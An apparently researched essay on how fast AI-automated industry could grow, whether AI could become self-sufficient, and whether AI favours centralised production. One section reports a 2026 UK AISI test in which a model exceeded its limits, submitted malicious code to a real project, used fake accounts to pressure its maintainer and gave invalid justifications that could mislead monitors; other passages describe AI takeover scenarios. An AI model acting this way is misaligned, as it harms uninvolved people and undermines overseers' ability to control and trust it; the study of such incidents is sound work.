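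*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, misaligned AI cooperates with governments while they build an economy run by robots, then kills nearly everyone in 2030, when people are in its way and it no longer needs their work. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo suggested that superintelligent AI could create a robot economy within months by converting car factories, which already make similar parts. At an intermediate stage, unskilled workers coached by AI might do the work. Soon after publication, Kokotajlo said that the scenario's main events would probably start in 2028 rather than 2027, and he has stressed that it is only one possible future.

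### What a self-sufficient industrial base would include

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposed that AI stops depending on humans, and becomes self-sufficient, when it could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, thought this plausible within five to ten years.

One robot that builds a copy of itself is an unlikely way to get there. Davidson and Hadshar expect a network of factories in which machines make parts for other machines, and the network as a whole can reproduce itself. It would need at least these parts:

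| Part of the network | What it provides | Work that still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | Quartz for silicon, metals, fuel | Clearing blockages; repairing equipment at remote sites |
| Chip factories | Processors for AI | Repairing and adjusting machines, often from experience |
| Power stations and grids | Electricity | Inspecting plant; replacing damaged lines |
| Data centres and cables | Computing and communication | Swapping failed parts; running cable through cramped spaces |
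| Machine and robot factories | Tools, robots, spare parts | Building one-off machines; setting up new lines |
| Transport | Movement between all the others | Loading awkward goods; repairing vehicles |

The list quickly grows to include most of the economy, since a chip factory also needs pure chemicals and a mine needs tyres. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, disagree widely about when machines could do all of this. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

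Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots' bodies. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because their software is poor, which AI research is likely to fix. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. A human body can work for decades and heal after a cut, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do a lot if engineers gave machines bigger knobs. Cotra adds that AI might bypass ordinary robots by inventing tiny or partly biological machines, which Lee thinks could take decades.

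They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have not written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies have a strong commercial reason to train AI on this work, because they want far more chips than existing factories can make. She also expects future systems to learn unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and experiments, badly at first and then better. Lee is unsure how much a chip factory would gain by replacing its remaining workers, since it has probably automated most of the routine work already.

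Companies might leave the last human jobs unautomated for a long time. In AI Prospects, Drexler describes assembling unique parts into specialised machinery as one of the hardest tasks to automate and one of the least important, because factories rarely do it. Lee likewise expects companies to buy specialised robots that do 95–99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. Leaving such tasks to people makes sense for a company trying to raise output, but an AI system trying to do without people would have to automate them too.

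Even if machines did 99% of the work that sustains AI systems, the rest could require hundreds of thousands of people. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. Suppose the number is 30 million. The remaining 1% of the work would occupy 300,000 people if they could always be where they were needed. But if the work is spread over 100,000 mines, substations and factories, and each site always needs one person within reach, covering the whole week takes about five people per site, or 500,000 in total. Lee illustrates the need for local workers with a mine in Chile, which needs somebody in that country.

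An AI system may not need to be self-sufficient to take over. Computer chips can last for years, so a system with a large stock could run for some time before it had to make new ones. Cotra calls self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and thinks governments should track the shrinking number of people such a system would still need. A system that needs a million willing workers has to keep a large part of society functioning, while one that needs only a few hundred could coerce them or find volunteers. Lee doubts that a few thousand people will be enough any time soon. Neither has a detailed count of who does what in AI's supply chain, and Cotra would like someone to make one.

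In a separate forum post, Ajeya Cotra describes a much later point, when every country relies entirely on an automated military. She thinks a takeover would then be trivial for AI systems that attempted one. A country could fully automate its military while many people still worked in its mines.

### Drexler's separate services

The four premises assume a single system, or a group of cooperating systems, with lasting aims. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that even extremely capable AI doesn't have to take this form. Developers could supply it as separate services, each of which would do a bounded task with a fixed amount of time and resources, deliver the result and stop. One service could help develop others. People would choose which services to use and what to do with the results, and no single agent would have a long-term aim for the whole business.

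Suppose the pump plant runs out of its usual bearings and buys three such services:

- The design service receives a specification for a housing that fits a more common bearing. It returns drawings and test results, and has no way to order anything.
- The factory service receives the approved drawings, a fixed quantity of metal and an order for 500 pumps. It can choose the order of cuts but can't change the design or make a 501st pump.
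- The logistics service receives 500 pumps and a list of addresses. It can choose routes, but not customers.

Any of the three could still have an unintended aim. For example, the design service might have learned to favour housings that use too much metal, but the plant could avoid the fault by giving its next job to a competitor. The service would have no money or machinery with which to protect itself, and a takeover would require all three to cooperate in secret. Drexler also suggests having rival systems propose plans and others criticise them, so that people can choose between several options. Splitting up the work would not stop people from misusing a materials-design service to find hazardous substances, because the same capability can be used for good or harm, as Chin notes of biological models that can serve medicine or weapons.

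Customers may want the three services joined into one agent. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) argues that a system that acts for itself will be faster and more useful than one that only advises. At the pump plant, the design service might propose a housing, the factory service might report that its tools can't cut it, and the logistics service might find that the metal for the next version will arrive too late. Suppose a workable design takes twelve rounds, with three handovers a round, and each handover waits an average of four hours for a person. The job takes 144 hours, or six days, but the plant has only four days' stock of bearings. A single agent might finish the job in an afternoon.

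The plant can still recover most of that time without a lasting agent. Ordinary software could pass files between the services and stop for human approval only twice, once for the final design and once before spending the money. Two four-hour waits add eight hours to the job, and the arrangement ends when the pumps arrive.

Open-ended work is harder to divide into separate tasks. The job of keeping a plant's pumps shipping never ends, and an agent that did it for a year would learn which suppliers exaggerate and which machines jam in humid weather. The plant could store these lessons in records that people can read and correct, and give the records to a new AI service each morning. But some of what the agent learned may be as hard to write down as a skilled operator's knowledge, and the owner would then lose something valuable by replacing the agent.

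The services may also be less separate than they look. If one company builds all three on the same model, they could share an unintended aim, just as the twenty flour mills shared a fault. They could also learn bad behavior from each other, as agents did in Vaid's experiments.

Drexler makes a good case that industry could use very capable AI without creating the kind of agent that the takeover argument requires. The case that companies will do so is weaker. Drexler accepts that people could build unified agents that might be dangerous. Developers already sell general agents that can carry out long tasks, and Prometheus is trying to build a general engineer. Avoiding such agents costs a company little for a job such as replacing a bearing, but much more for running a whole plant, where an agent would have the most power.

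### The UK institute's test of July 2026

A recent test provides some direct evidence on whether capable agents stay within their limits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm.

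Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. It calls the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". An OpenAI model also broke the rules, though less often.

The test conditions were unusual. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to see what they can do. According to The Record, the institute accepted that its choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the instructions for some challenges also mistakenly ruled out the network that the intended solution required. In seven of ten such runs, Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route anyway.

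The model may have thought everything was part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned this way, but with invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models. They warn that such justifications could make agents harder to monitor, since a person or program reading the reasoning might accept a bad excuse.

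Newer Claude models attacked far less often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, while UK AISI can't rule out that the models behaved better because they recognised a test. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), however, OpenAI's newer model attacked more often than two of its predecessors.

Serious cases appear to be rare in Anthropic's records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and no others as severe. All four happened in security tests where a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet. Most of the other transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they are weak evidence of what the models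 would have done with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after these disclosures. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stated that developers still can't guarantee that agents will always behave as intended.

These incidents support only a weak version of the first premise. Capable agents sometimes ignore limits and deceive people, but here they did so to complete the tasks they were given. The incidents provide no evidence that a model had a lasting aim of its own or wanted power. They do suggest that giving Drexler's services bounded tasks offers little protection unless their access and resources are bounded too. Mythos 5 had to retrieve one piece of data, but with open access to the internet it went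 far outside that task, and according to XenoSpectrum it stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

None of these tests put an agent in charge of a factory, and security tests invite attacks, unlike routine industrial tasks such as ordering pumps. The equivalent in industry might be an agent that forges a certificate when it can't find a certified supplier. A plant's permissions and separate safety systems would block many such actions, but an industrial agent would work for months and have many more chances to misbehave. An agent that handled 1,000 tasks a day and broke its limits in one out of 100,000 would do so about once every 100 days.

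## How fast automated industry could spread and grow

Slow change gives people time to notice and correct mistakes. If an AI agent running a plant breaks its limits once every 100 days, the owner can investigate each case and fix the cause, provided that a thousand other plants haven't installed the same agent in the meantime. Slow change also gives competitors and other countries time to copy whoever is ahead, which makes it harder for anyone to gain lasting power over the rest.

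The faster industry grows, the more it changes before new laws take effect. In July 2026 the European Union postponed some of its rules on high-risk AI by sixteen months. In that time, an economy growing at 2% a year gets less than 3% bigger, while industrial output that doubled every year would become two and a half times as large. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a few years, and that governments would then face a series of hard-to-reverse decisions on matters such as new weapons of mass destruction.

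### The three stages of an industrial explosion

In an industrial explosion, growth in physical production accelerates rapidly once automated factories can build more automated factories. Davidson and Hadshar describe the idea in a 2025 note, but warn that they are less confident than usual in the note's methods and conclusions. They expect the explosion to begin after AI has taken over most office work, because office work leaves plenty of written records for AI to learn from, while data about physical work is expensive to collect. A developer can also run millions of copies of a new AI model at once, but would need years to build millions of robots.

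Automated industry could develop in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots and other machines replace those workers, and factories can build copies of themselves without people. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build almost anything that physics allows. Smaller machines should be able to copy themselves faster, just as bacteria reproduce faster than larger organisms.

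Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold without any new robots. They get this figure by multiplying three estimates:

- Constant advice from AI makes the average manual worker about twice as productive, which is close to the level of the best workers today.
- Better planning makes the average firm about three times as productive, like today's top firms.
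- Office workers who have lost their jobs to AI double the number of manual workers.

The product is twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to ten. Even ten is probably too high. Top firms are partly ahead because they hire good workers, so the calculation may count some of the same gain twice. Extra workers also don't always raise output in proportion. For example, doubling the workers in a foundry with only one furnace won't double its output. However, a reader's comment on their work relays David Manheim's objection that AI direction could raise output by much more if the best workers are many times better than the average, not just twice as good.

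This gain happens only once. Continued growth depends on the second stage, and above all on how long the first generation of self-reproducing factories takes to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this doubling time in two ways.

Davidson and Hadshar first compare what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If they had made nothing but more factories, they would have needed about two years to double those buildings and equipment. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this estimate to a year or less because AI could run the plants better, and around the clock.

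Their other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months. Because building the new robot factories very quickly would be expensive, they lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year because they expect AI to replace costly engineers. At the end of their appendix, however, they say the first doubling would take "a few years", which is much longer.

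Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up. Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. If robots become half as expensive to build, the same factories can build twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. In the economy as a whole, costs have halved after about three doublings of production. In chemicals, halving costs has taken from one to ten doublings. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates one doubling for robots but doesn't publish its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to five.

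### Six years or thirty-six

Suppose the first doubling takes *T* years, and the growth rate doubles after every *n* doublings. The first *n* doublings take *nT* years, the next *n* take half as long, and so on:

total time = *nT*(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2*nT*

If *T* is one year and *n* is three, the stages last 3 years, 1.5 years, 0.75 years and so on, and the total approaches six years. Output is 8 times its original level after three years, 64 times after four and a half, and 512 times after five and a quarter. Output would become infinite at six years, so physical limits have to stop the process before then.

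Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to limit how many robots can be run. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each used as little energy as a human body. When they wrote, manufacturers had made 100,000 humanoid robots at most, so reaching 100 trillion would take about thirty doublings. On their middle estimate, the number of robots would by then be doubling every few hours. They prefer a more cautious estimate of days or weeks for the fastest doubling time, partly because rats can double their numbers in about six weeks. They acknowledge that the calculation leaves out factories and other infrastructure, which might improve more slowly and so slow the growth in robots.

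The world's stock of industrial robots most recently took about six years to double. If *T* is six, the same sum gives 36 years.

| Time for the first doubling | Growth rate doubles after 1 doubling | After 3 doublings | After 5 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| 3 years | 6 years | 18 years | 30 years |
| 6 years | 12 years | 36 years | 60 years |

Both numbers count equally in the formula, but the first doubling time matters more in the early years. In six years, an economy that doubles every year grows 64-fold, even if it never speeds up, while one whose first doubling takes six years only doubles.

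The choice between one year and six depends mainly on whether machines have already replaced human labour. The six-year figure comes from robots that people build, install and repair, while the one-year figure assumes full automation from the start. Cotra and Lee disagree by several decades on the timing of full automation.

### Binder's input-output tables

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar doubling time with better data. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aluminium smelting, for example, might buy electricity, ore and machining. Other tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. Together the tables show how fast the industries could collectively reproduce themselves if they reinvested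 everything they made.

In Binder's model, robots and computers replace workers, and production methods stay as they were in 2017. Output then doubles about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If people consume half the output, it doubles every 20 months. Today's economy grows much more slowly because a new factory is of little use without workers to staff it. People therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

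Growth would start more slowly because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The price of robots hardly affects how fast the economy grows. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, it still doubles in just over two years if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects.

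One commenter on that post questioned whether demand would keep up, asking who would want a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings, so production could grow a lot before demand ran short. Another commenter replied that an arms race could absorb any amount of production after that, which is plausible but worrying.

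A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder's series partly accepts this. It argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen, and adds that this "may be right".

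### What a head start is worth

Binder points out that if two countries' industries both double every year, the one that starts two years earlier has four times the other's output. At 2% annual growth, the same head start gives it only about 4% more output.

Acceleration would widen the gap even if the follower grew exactly as the leader had. In the six-year example, suppose the follower starts two years after the leader. By the leader's third year, its output is 8 times the original level and the follower's is twice, a ratio of four to one. Two years later, the leader is at 256 times and the follower at 8, a ratio of 32 to one.

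In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and why an economy twice the size of its rival's could amount to a thirty-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Thirty years is roughly how long an economy takes to double when it grows at a little over 2% a year. But a country with twice the output would still have to turn the extra output into research, and the research into working equipment, before its weapons were thirty years ahead.

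The country with the best AI might not gain this advantage. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to develop general AI but still win the race to build up industry. Denain and Rivière (2026) give some reason to take that possibility seriously in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They estimate that building a robot factory would take six to nine months in China, if money were not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. China also already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

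Followers sometimes catch up. The American company Boston Dynamics made the best-known four-legged robots, but Chinese manufacturers have undercut its prices by more than 90%, and one of them, Unitree, now has about 40% of the world market. The four-to-one calculation leaves out imitation, imports, espionage and alliances, any of which could help a follower more than its own factories do. But these take time, and they would help much less against a leader whose output doubled every few months.

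### Electrification and the case for decades

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new technology changes an economy only after three slow processes. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies develop applications that use it. Those applications then spread into everyday use across firms and institutions, which is called diffusion. A breakthrough in methods doesn't remove the limits on application development or diffusion.

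Their main historical example, drawn from the economic historian Paul David, is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners just replaced the engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when owners rearranged the whole building around the production line. They also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers, and they learned how mostly by trial and error. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity.

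A factory could waste AI in the same way. If an agent can reschedule the pump plant in ten seconds but the foreman still prints the schedule once a day, the plant gains very little until somebody changes the foreman's job.

Safety concerns slow the development of applications, as they did with self-driving cars. The AI system AlphaZero could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But developers had to expand testing gradually to avoid endangering people, so the process took more than two decades.

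Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a gap between capability and reliability. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to redesign a pump housing and order the parts, and gets each step right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will complete the job without a mistake only 37% of the time. A second agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will do so 90% of the time. Both agents would look impressive in a short demonstration, but a factory could use only the second without a lot of checking.

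The knowledge AI needs may also be hard to get, because much of it is tacit and companies may refuse to share the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to learn many jobs separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but by one estimate they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours.

Binder replies that diffusion would delay an industrial explosion by a few years, which is small compared with the uncertainty over whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He thinks AI workers will spread through the economy more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, because a factory can take on a skilled machinist without being rebuilt.

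The comparison is fair for an AI that learns on the job as well as a person does. A new machinist needs months to learn how a particular plant works, but an AI could learn this once, and its owner could then copy it to twenty similar plants. If every plant needs its own long period of trial and error, Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable looks much more likely.

### The slowest task

Economists also argue that if production requires many different tasks, the slowest one would limit total output even if every company adopted AI tomorrow. Suppose AI designs pumps instantly and robots assemble each one in a minute, but each pump must spend an hour on the plant's only test bench. The plant then can't ship more than 24 pumps a day.

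Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of the American economy around such "weak links". Its most important number is the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set it at 0.3, which means not very easily. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes, total output rises to

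(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

times its previous level. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, makes up a third. Infinite productivity at all of it would raise output by just under a fifth.

This has some historical support. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Desktop computing power has increased about 100-million-fold since the early 1970s without any lasting rise in growth.

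In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If machines across the whole economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060. But if some essential tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

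Their results are preliminary. They asked ChatGPT which tasks industry had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, based on a forecast that robots will match people at general physical work around the end of this decade. Weak links would remain, but the need for human workers would no longer hold back the economy.

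Binder and the economists seem to disagree most when machines can do nineteen tasks out of twenty. The formula above gives an increase in output of about 3.6 times, whereas Binder expects a twentyfold increase. Much of the gap arises because Binder moves everyone who loses their job into the last task, while the formula leaves that task's output unchanged. Moving them would work well if the last task were packing boxes, but less well if it were repairing chip-making machines, which takes years to learn.

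After that, growth again depends on the last task. Binder thinks people would probably have automated it by the time the economy had grown twentyfold. If they can't, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that a single essential physical task that no machine can do at any price would leave the economy in need of human labour, even with unlimited computing power. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. The models mostly give similar results for an economy in which machines can do everything, but they don't predict when that will be.

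### Gears, oil and permits

The same reasoning applies to physical inputs. Denain and Rivière, who work at the research group Epoch AI, looked for the part that would run out first if demand for robots rose suddenly. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 of them. If all the reducers now produced went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year, about thirty times the number that manufacturers built in 2025.

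Reducers are easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think strong demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. If that demand arrived at the end of 2027, they think making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume ordinary human managers and workers, and mostly leave out robots that help build other robots. Even at 10 million a year, it would take a long time to replace the billions of people who do physical work.

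Wartime production suggests that output of a single product can grow this fast. American output of fighter planes nearly tripled each year during the Second World War. Building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing was harder, and took the United States four years and huge amounts of government money.

Raw materials would probably slow explosive industrial growth without preventing it. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, mines might need two or three times as much equipment to produce the same amount of copper or nickel as the best ores ran out, but mining is such a small part of the economy that this would hardly change the growth rate. Oil is a bigger problem, because expanding the stock of factories and machines fourfold with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil. With a switch from fossil fuels to solar, batteries and nuclear power, the doubling time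 would be closer to two years than one.

Some of the series' readers think chips would be the real bottleneck, because factories for the most advanced chips need machines that are very hard to make in greater numbers. Binder doubts this because chips are a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs. But he hadn't studied the question in detail, and a shortage of chips could still limit growth if nothing can replace them.

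Delays for permits and grid connections could slow growth more than a shortage of any material. If machinery and steel sat idle for two years while each new plant waited for permission to start, an economy that would otherwise double every year would double every two years, because so much of its capital would be producing nothing. A ten-year wait would stretch the doubling time to about four and a half years, which is still faster than any large economy has grown for long. The delay would slow growth less if owners could get permission before they bought the machinery.

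A government can also refuse permission altogether. Binder expects refusals to fail in the long run because some other state or country would accept the factories and become much richer. Binder may underestimate how long governments can hold out for reasons other than money. A government would have a much stronger reason to give in if it feared its neighbours than if it only envied their wealth.

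### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

So far, AI has advanced much faster than the economy around it. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, noted in May that three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable.

Software should be the easiest industry for AI to transform, since it needs no factory and AI is very good at writing code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan article from September 2026.

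Weak links can account for numbers like these. Suppose writing code took 36% of the work behind each release. If programmers did that part 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. The rest of the work might be deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. Much of the extra code may also not have been worth releasing. In either case, a factory has more steps than a software company and its mistakes cost more, so the gap between how much tools speed up individual tasks and how much finished output grows could well be larger.

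How fast robot production is growing depends on the type of robot. Denain and Rivière estimate that production of humanoid robots doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025, while production of robotic arms was on track to double in eight years. Humanoid production started from almost nothing, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Robotic arms do real work in factories, so they are the better guide to industry today, but they would be a poor guide after a breakthrough in robots' ability to do general work.

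Ordinary growth figures can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect to see them for some time. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the economy follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether or not machines can eventually do every task. Binder doesn't expect explosive growth before AI can do people's cognitive work, and he thinks current systems are not close to that.

### Slow change that nobody can control

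Some critics of the "normal technology" view accept that AI may spread slowly but deny that this makes it controllable. They argue that slow adoption is a fact about companies and governments, and that we can learn little from it about the technology itself or what the world will look like once they have adopted it.

Automation could create a national risk even if it spread too slowly to count as an explosion. If one of the twenty flour mills switched to the same scheduling model each year, the change would take two decades. Each switch might go smoothly, but by the end one fault could still stop all the country's flour production. Kulveit and colleagues' account of people gradually losing influence doesn't require speed either.

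Some dangers also arrive before the economic benefits. The agent that attacked a real software project in the UK institute's test did not need any company to reorganise itself around AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. Production depends on every link in the chain, so an attacker has to break only one to disrupt it. An AI that excelled only at software would do little for economic growth, but it could help someone hack the financial system.

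Other critics don't accept the slow timetable because they expect AI to start improving itself. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives this a 60% chance of happening by 2028. On this view, the first country to develop self-improving AI might gain a lasting advantage over the others.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that slowness was only ever part of their case. They also want audits, limits on access and investment in resilience, and a slow pace would give governments time to put these in place. The critics are right that extra time helps only if governments use it, as Montana's weakened law and the delayed European rules show. But governments can correct a flawed law much more easily over twenty years than over two.

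### What would favour each side

The strongest evidence for fast growth would come from companies that make robots and machine tools. If their output rose quickly while they needed fewer and fewer workers, even for repairing machines and setting up new lines, the first doubling time would be falling from six years towards one. A second sign would be automation taking much less time in the tenth plant of a kind than in the first. If the first took three years and the tenth took three weeks, AI would be applying what it had learned in earlier plants, and the comparison with electrification would look weak.

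Electricity generation would be a clearer measure of industrial growth than robot sales, because almost everything a growing industry does requires electricity. If a country with fully automated industry were on course to double its electricity generation within about four years, that would support Binder's model.

The slow view would gain support if robots kept performing well in demonstrations but needed somebody nearby in every factory, or if each company took years to rearrange its work. Continued weak growth in software releases, even though models are now much better at code, would also support it. If robots that can do most manual work went on sale by the end of 2027, and manufacturers were still making fewer than 1.5 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, even Denain and Rivière's cautious estimate would have been too high. Rising wages for electricians and maintenance workers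 would suggest that people were still the bottleneck, but Binder also expects a rush to hire such workers early in a boom. The two explanations could be distinguished by whether the rush ended as the robots arrived.

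## Why AI could make central control of production more efficient

Fast industrial growth gives a small group power over everyone else only if that group can direct what the factories make. Economists have long had good reason to doubt that anyone could do this well for a whole economy, because central planners don't know enough. AI may weaken this objection. If it does, companies could centralise production simply because it is profitable, without anyone plotting to take control.

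### Hayek's knowledge problem

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted that if one mind had all the facts about an economy, finding the best use of its resources would be a matter of pure logic. But nobody has all the facts. Much of the useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. At the pump plant, the foreman may know that one lathe drifts in cold weather, and the buyer may know a supplier who will find fifty extra bearings for an old customer.

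Statistics can't give a planner this knowledge, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in quality or location. The knowledge also goes out of date. Hayek thought economic problems arise only because things change, so a plan for an unchanging world would be far easier to write. He concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions.

That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices provide that information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. Hayek claimed only that they adjust in the right direction without anyone giving an order, not that they adjust perfectly. He also described a middle option between central planning and competition, in which organised industries do the planning. He called this monopoly and said that few people like it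 when they see it.

### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens to Hayek's argument if AI can do all the cognitive work that people do. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. No contract can cover every situation, so whoever owns the ovens has the decision rights, meaning they decide whatever the contract leaves open.

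Everyone then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they divide the proceeds according to what each could have added to the business. A manager who owns the ovens could carry on alone if talks broke down, and can therefore bargain for a larger share, which gives the manager more reason to make the effort.

Headquarters has the advantage when the cafés depend on each other. Let *λ* be the number of times more that a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés together. Let *α* be the fraction of the ordinary value of that effort which the manager could get alone. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

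*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

If a manager could get half the value alone, coordination would have to make effort more than 2.5 times as productive.

When managers know things they can't pass on, as in Hayek's argument, local ownership always produces more than central ownership. Headquarters can't use the ovens without that knowledge, so owning them gives it no extra reason to invest, while managers who lose them have less reason to invest.

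AI changes this by turning know-how into data that a company can copy and move. It can read old paper records, learn skilled work from recordings of experts, and find patterns that no person could list. Once headquarters has the managers' knowledge, the formula above applies again.

Headquarters must also be able to use what it has collected. Suppose there are *N* local units and headquarters can process information about only *K* of them. The condition becomes

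*λ* > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1))

Suppose a company has twenty flour mills and an *α* of one half. If its head office can keep track of five mills, central ownership is sure to be more efficient only when coordination makes effort more than 6.2 times as productive. If AI lets the office keep track of all twenty, that threshold falls to about 1.6.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that firms will grow larger, industries will become more concentrated and local managers will have less authority. They find early signs in retail. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell each branch when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," its co-founder said. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock.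 The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and have over 40% today.

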